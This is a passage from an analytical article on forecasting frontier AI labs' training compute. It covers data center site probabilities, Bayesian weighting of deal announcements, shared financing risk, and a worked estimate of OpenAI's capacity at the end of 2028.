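A lab with the chips and power for a planned training run can also decide not to start it. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues, so the chips need not sit idle.

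Forecasters could not easily have predicted this from Anthropic's own documents. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published a month earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the IPO filing that Anthropic would not slow down frontier development on its own. OpenAI had already made a shorter pause. According to The Rundown AI, it disclosed in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards.

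A six-week delay to a training run matters a great deal when forecasting which lab will have the largest run by the end of the year, but much less when forecasting compute in 2027 or 2028. The delayed run could even be larger. If Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, it grows about 17% in six weeks, so the same share of its budget would buy more compute in January than in November. A long pause across the industry would matter more for those later years, because labs might use the capacity to serve customers and sign contracts that keep it there.

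### Which step adds the most uncertainty

Each step can be compared by dividing the top of its plausible range by the bottom.

| Step | Range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a lab's compute in its largest run, while the run lasts | 13% to 50% | 3.8 |
| Utilization | 15% to 35% | 2.3 |
| Length of the run | 90 to 165 days | 1.8 |

The low end of the range for this share comes from DeepMind's largest listed site, and the high end from the highest estimate for GPT-4.5. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster was roughly 15% of Meta's AI compute at the time, which is near the low end.

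Multiplying the low values of the three factors together, and then the high values, gives a 16-fold range, but a real run is unlikely to be at the same extreme on all three. If the factors vary independently, the range is closer to 5.5-fold, and the share of compute that goes to the largest run accounts for more than 60% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster will therefore usually gain more from finding out how many chips a lab has put on one model than from refining the utilization estimate.

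For a forecast about one company and one site, who uses the site can matter even more. A lab that rents out the whole site gets no training compute from it, even if the forecaster's other estimates are accurate.

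## Turning the evidence into a forecast

A forecaster can combine the evidence on contracts, money, chips, power and construction in six steps:

1. Start with the compute that is running now and extend its recent growth to the target date.
2. List the separate sites and contracts that could add capacity by then, in gigawatts of IT power.
3. Give each one a chance of operating by the target date, based on its contract, financing, power supply and construction.
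4. Multiply each size by its chance, add up the results, and add an allowance for capacity that is not on the list.
5. Cap the new capacity at what chip production and powered buildings allow.
6. Convert the total into operations per second and apply the share that goes to training.

As a formula:

training compute = [G₀ × h₀ + min(Σ pᵢgᵢ + U, K) × h₁] × c × s × u × t

- G₀ is the IT power the lab already uses, and h₀ is the number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt in that fleet.
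- gᵢ is the size of site i, and pᵢ is its chance of operating by the target date. If a site opens in stages, pᵢ is the share of its capacity that the forecaster expects to be running. Σ means adding up all the sites.
- U is new capacity that is not on the list, such as chips the lab will rent from a cloud company at an undisclosed site.
- K is the cap on new capacity, and "min" means taking the smaller of the two amounts.
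- h₁ is the number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt of new chips.
- c is the H100's peak speed, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.
- s is the share of the lab's compute that works on its largest training run, u is utilization and t is the length of the run in seconds.

The growth trend from step 1 is a check on the formula's answer, not an input to it. A forecaster whose site list implies much faster growth than the trend should have a specific reason to expect that faster growth.

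"Operating" needs a strict definition. Bajarin counts a megawatt only when the site has power and equipment, technicians have commissioned it, and it is ready to earn money from AI work. By that standard, Bajarin expects less capacity to be available in 2027 and 2028, and fewer companies to control it, than public plans imply.

A site needs all four things in step 3, so its chance should be no higher than that of the least likely one. Multiplying the four chances would usually give too low a figure because they aren't independent. Lenders, for example, often wait for a lease and a power supply before they lend. Four chances of 80% multiply to 41%, but much of the uncertainty in each may be shared, which would make the site's chance higher.

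### Why a headline moves the forecast so little

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It works with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's compute will grow fast, reaching at least 13 GW by the end of 2028. The table shows how three pieces of evidence would change that probability. The percentages in the second and third columns are assumptions.

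| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if growth is fast | Chance if growth is slow | Ratio | New probability of fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent for 10 GW | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Take-or-pay lease for 1 GW | 70% | 35% | 2 | 67% |
| 1 GW substation switched on, on schedule | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |

The letter of intent should barely change a forecast, because OpenAI would probably sign one whether growth was going to be fast or slow. In either case, the lab would want to impress investors and reserve chips, the chipmaker would want to show demand, and signing requires little of them. A substation finished on schedule is stronger evidence, because it takes a developer and a utility years of work, and few of them would do that for a campus with no funding or customer.

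Parts of a data center can open months after its substation nears completion. At Abilene, Epoch AI thought the 1 GW substation looked nearly complete in January 2026, but it puts the opening of the last two buildings in November.

With these numbers, the absence of a letter would be stronger evidence than a letter. The chance of seeing no letter is 10% if growth is fast and 25% if it is slow, a ratio of 0.4, so seeing none would lower the probability of fast growth from 50% to 29%.

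Repeated headlines about one deal count as one piece of evidence. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise a probability from 50% to 86%, but ten articles about the same letter should raise it only to 55%. The July and August headlines about OpenAI's Ohio campus, including Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026), belong in one row of the site list. At most 0.8 GW of that campus is due by the end of 2028.

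Even an advanced deal can fail. OpenAI's abandoned expansion at Abilene already had its paperwork and financing in place, according to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026).

### One financing stop, many late sites

Sites that share lenders, owners or suppliers can all fail for the same reason. The simplest way to include this is to imagine two possible worlds, one where money stays available and one where a financing stop hits every site at once. Each site gets a chance in each world. If q is the chance of a stop, the site's overall chance is:

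p = (1 − q) × chance with normal funding + q × chance after a stop

Suppose five 1 GW sites each have a 70% chance of opening on time with normal funding and a 20% chance after a stop. If the probability of a stop, q, is 20%, each site has a 60% overall chance of opening on time, so the expected on-time total is 3 GW.

| | Sites treated as independent | One shared financing stop |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 3 GW | 3 GW |
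| Chance that none opens on time | 1% | 7% |
| Chance that at most one opens on time | 9% | 17% |

The average is the same, but the shared event doubles the chance of a very bad result. To get the full range of outcomes, a forecaster can simulate the future thousands of times, deciding in each run first whether a stop occurs and then which sites open. The cap K has to apply within each run, because applying it only to the average would leave some runs with more capacity than the industry could deliver.

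A stop would affect some sites more than others. A builder that has already borrowed what it needs can usually finish, as most large telecom carriers did with their main routes. A site that still needs loans for its buildings or chips would probably be delayed.

### Worked example: OpenAI at the end of 2028

OpenAI has not published its capacity for the end of 2026, but Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW. OpenAI's spending provides a check on those forecasts. It spent about $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and had about 1.1 GW on average, so it paid roughly $14 billion per gigawatt per year. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At the 2025 price, that implies about 5.8 GW by the end of the year. But the price of renting chips has risen by about 30%, and if OpenAI paid that increase on all its compute, the estimate falls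 to 3.7 GW. The three cases below therefore start from 4, 5 and 6 GW.

Most of the known new sites are in Epoch AI's April 2026 list of Stargate projects. Epoch expected five of the seven US sites to be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028, so even a short delay would push their last buildings past the target date, though their first buildings should open earlier. The table converts facility power to IT power by dividing by 1.4 where no better figure exists, and all the probabilities are assumptions.

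| New capacity | IT power | Evidence | Chance with normal funding | Chance after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1.4 GW | Roofing under way in April; first building due in late 2026 | 80% | 50% |
| Milam County, Texas | 0.9 GW | Steel frame up in March | 75% | 40% |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 0.9 GW | Foundations; grid power | 65% | 25% |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.0 GW | Foundations; grid power | 65% | 25% |
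| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1.6 GW | Foundations, but no gas pipeline | 10% | 0% |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 0.2 GW | Some cleared land | 40% | 10% |
| Pike County, Ohio, first phase | 0.8 GW | Signed lease and guarantee | 45% | 10% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.7 GW | Under construction | 60% | 30% |
| TensorWave | 0.5 GW | Six-year contract | 75% | 30% |

Dina (2026) reported the last contract, for 457 MW of AMD chips, in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. The size of the Emirates site comes from Epoch AI's projection of 2.0 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

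In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the New Mexico site in the fourth quarter of 2028. But Knuhtsen and colleagues based their 2029 date on problems with the gas pipeline's route. New Mexico's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators had opened a full review that required the pipeline company to study other routes. The company said in its filings that no workable alternative existed. This specific evidence about the pipeline deserves more weight than a general construction timetable, so the site gets 10%.

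The nine rows total 8.0 GW. Weighting each row's capacity by its probability gives an expected total of 4.4 GW with normal funding and 2.0 GW if funding stops. Oracle is due to own the hardware at four of these sites, which total 4.9 GW, and SoftBank or its subsidiary SB Energy backs another 1.9 GW. About 85% of the listed capacity therefore depends on two groups of companies.

OpenAI will also have capacity that is not on the list, from its cloud suppliers and from AMD and Broadcom chips with no known site. Unlisted projects made up about half of the openings in SynMax's check, so the middle case assumes almost as much unlisted capacity as listed.

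The cap is the lower of two limits:

- Chipmakers will probably supply about 76 GW in 2027 and 2028 together. If OpenAI can get at most 20% of that, its limit is 15 GW.
- Goldman Sachs expected 13.7 GW of data centers to open in the US in 2026. If openings grow by 30% a year, about 41 GW will open over the following two years. If OpenAI can get at most a third, its limit is 14 GW.

The 20%, the 30% and the third are all assumptions.

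| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running at the end of 2026 | 4 GW | 5 GW | 6 GW | Spending and outside forecasts |
| Listed sites | 2.0 GW | 4.4 GW | 8.0 GW | Known sizes, assumed chances |
| Capacity not on the list | 1 GW | 4 GW | 8 GW | Assumption |
| New capacity after the 14 GW cap | 3 GW | 8.4 GW | 14 GW | Calculated |
| Total IT power at the end of 2028 | 7 GW | 13 GW | 20 GW | Calculated |
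| H100-equivalents per new gigawatt | 2.0 million | 2.5 million | 3.0 million | Assumption |
| Total H100-equivalents | 10 million | 27 million | 49 million | Calculated |

The last row uses 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt for the existing fleet. The high figure for new chips matches Epoch AI's projection for Shackelford County. The low case assumes that financing stops, and only the high case reaches the cap. Given a 20% chance that financing stops, it is reasonable to assign a 10% chance to less than 7 GW and a 10% chance to more than 20 GW.

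Three other methods give similar answers. If OpenAI kept its end-of-2026 share of the world's AI power, it would have about 12 GW. Its own targets imply more. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that an OpenAI memo planned for 30 GW by 2030, of which the company had identified just over 8 GW. Quartz (2026) reported that the same memo forecast a "low-double-digit" number of gigawatts within about a year. If that means 12 GW at the end of 2027, growth at a constant percentage rate to 30 GW at the end of 2030 would give just over 16 GW at the end of 2028. The middle case is about a fifth below that.

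The third check is OpenAI's budget. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares the company's February and July plans for spending through 2030. If OpenAI pays the Oracle contract's price of about $13 billion per gigawatt per year and its capacity grows steadily from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, the February plan would pay for about 9 GW at the end of 2028 and the July plan about 12 GW.

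If OpenAI puts a quarter of its compute on one model for 120 days at 25% utilization, the middle-case capacity would allow a training run of 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 70 times Grok 4's training compute. That share is 6.6 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI projects for any single site, so the run would have to span several campuses.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

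| Input | Range | H100-equivalents at the end of 2028 | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity not on the list | 1 to 8 GW | 19 to 37 million | 1.9 |
| Listed sites | 2.0 to 8.0 GW | 21 to 36 million | 1.7 |
| H100-equivalents per new gigawatt | 2.0 to 3.0 million | 22 to 31 million | 1.4 |
| Running at the end of 2026 | 4 to 6 GW | 25 to 28 million | 1.1 |

Of the individual inputs, the capacity missing from public lists affects the forecast most. A financing stop would affect it even more because it would lower both listed and unlisted capacity, cutting the middle case in half to 13 million. The size of the largest training run still depends most on the share of compute that OpenAI puts on one model, which has a 3.8-fold range.

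### How earlier forecasts used announcements

Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario is old enough to check. Dean estimated the world total from the supply chain, mainly chip packaging and memory, and divided it among companies using their spending announcements. The table compares the forecast for the end of 2025 with later estimates by Epoch AI.

| End of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
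|---|---|---|
| World compute, H100-equivalents | 18 million | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
| World power | 15 GW | 30 GW |
| Google | 4.0 million | About 5 million owned, 4 million running |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.3 million owned |
| xAI | 1.5 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million in use |

Dean's forecast of the world total was very close. The figure of 40 million for the end of 2026 will probably be a little low, since Nvidia's output alone should take the total sold past it. Dean's power forecast was half of what Epoch AI estimates, because Dean assumed each H100-equivalent would need about 750 watts.

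The results for individual companies suggest that an announcement's reliability depends on the announcer's finances. Google and Meta had announced capital budgets of $75 billion and $65 billion for 2025 and could pay for them from their own cash flow. Dean's forecasts for both were within about 20% of what they owned. For xAI, Dean relied on its announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers, and the forecast was more than double the actual figure. Three companies are too few to establish a firm rule, but the difference is large.

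Dean's training forecasts look less accurate. Dean predicted that a leading lab would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2025, about twice the compute of Grok 4, which xAI released that July. Dean also expected a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027. In the worked example's middle case, OpenAI reaches that scale nearly two years later. One reason for the gap is that Dean assumed training runs took 40% of a lab's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's final runs in 2024 accounted for about 7% of spending, though Dean's category included more than final runs.

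Europe 2031 also doesn't use announcements to estimate its world total. It starts from a forecast of 435 GW by 2030 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and lowers it to about 300 GW at the end of 2030 because of supply bottlenecks. It uses announced projects only to estimate each region's share, and assumes that most of the European ones go ahead. If developers built only half of Europe's planned growth, the region would have about 11 GW in 2031 instead of 21 GW, but the world total would barely change because other buyers would take the chips.

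Epoch AI's site-by-site projections use announcements for planned sizes, and their dates have mostly been a few months too early.

A forecast based on a site list can also be far too low. FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* predicted 2.2 GW for the end of 2027, mainly by counting Abilene and other named Stargate sites. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, most of it rented at other sites, and Abilene has since added about 0.6 GW. OpenAI has therefore probably passed the forecast a year early.

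### The best evidence for each time horizon

For forecasts up to a year ahead, installed hardware is the best evidence. A data center that will be running by the target date usually has its roof on already. For the largest sites, Epoch AI expects 80% of its compute estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, and its opening dates to be accurate to within three months. For other sites, those margins widen to a factor of 1.5 and six months. This close to the target date, announcements add little except the name of the user.

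For forecasts one to two years ahead, construction and chip orders are more useful. Developers have at least cleared the land for most of the buildings that will open in that time, and chip designers have started paying for memory and packaging. Forecasters also need to allow for delays and for sites missing from their list.

For forecasts more than two years ahead, deals and capital plans are among the few sources of evidence about individual companies. Signed leases are the strongest of these. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reported that, as of June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, but had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. A forecaster who looked only at Anthropic's own capital spending would have missed almost all of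 its future capacity.

Capital plans are much easier to change. OpenAI's plan rose by 43% in five months, although Stan notes that the July figure may include infrastructure that the February figure left out. Totals also depend on what the reader includes. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) is based on the same October filing from which Kahn got as much as $750 billion.

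Long-range forecasts of total capacity also vary widely. According to The Information, banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs project 100 GW or more of AI compute coming to the US by 2030, while RAND and others project over 300 GW. Europe 2031's path implies about 200 GW. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment in removing those bottlenecks could lead to higher growth after 2030. A long-range forecast therefore needs a wide range both above and below its central estimate.

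### Events that should change the forecast

Each of these events would change a specific input in the OpenAI example:

- OpenAI publishes its capacity for the end of 2026. That figure replaces the estimate of 4 to 6 GW.
- Oracle or SoftBank struggles to borrow, or lenders pull back from AI projects generally. The chance of a financing stop rises above 20%, which lowers the chances of all the sites together.
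- The first buildings in Pike County show little progress by mid-2027. If the developer has not even cleared the land by then, the chance should be much less than 45%.
- Federal regulators approve a route for the New Mexico pipeline. The site's chance rises, though the builder would still need time to lay the pipe.
- Nvidia's supply commitments fall for a reason other than cheaper memory. The chip limit in the cap comes down.
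- OpenAI lowers its own targets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported in November that the company was discussing this after candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won US elections.
- OpenAI rents a site to another company, as xAI did with Colossus 1. The site drops out of the forecast for OpenAI.

A new letter of intent with no site, lender or opening date changes none of these inputs. If it later leads to a lease or a construction loan, the forecaster can add the site to the list or, if it is already there, raise its probability.
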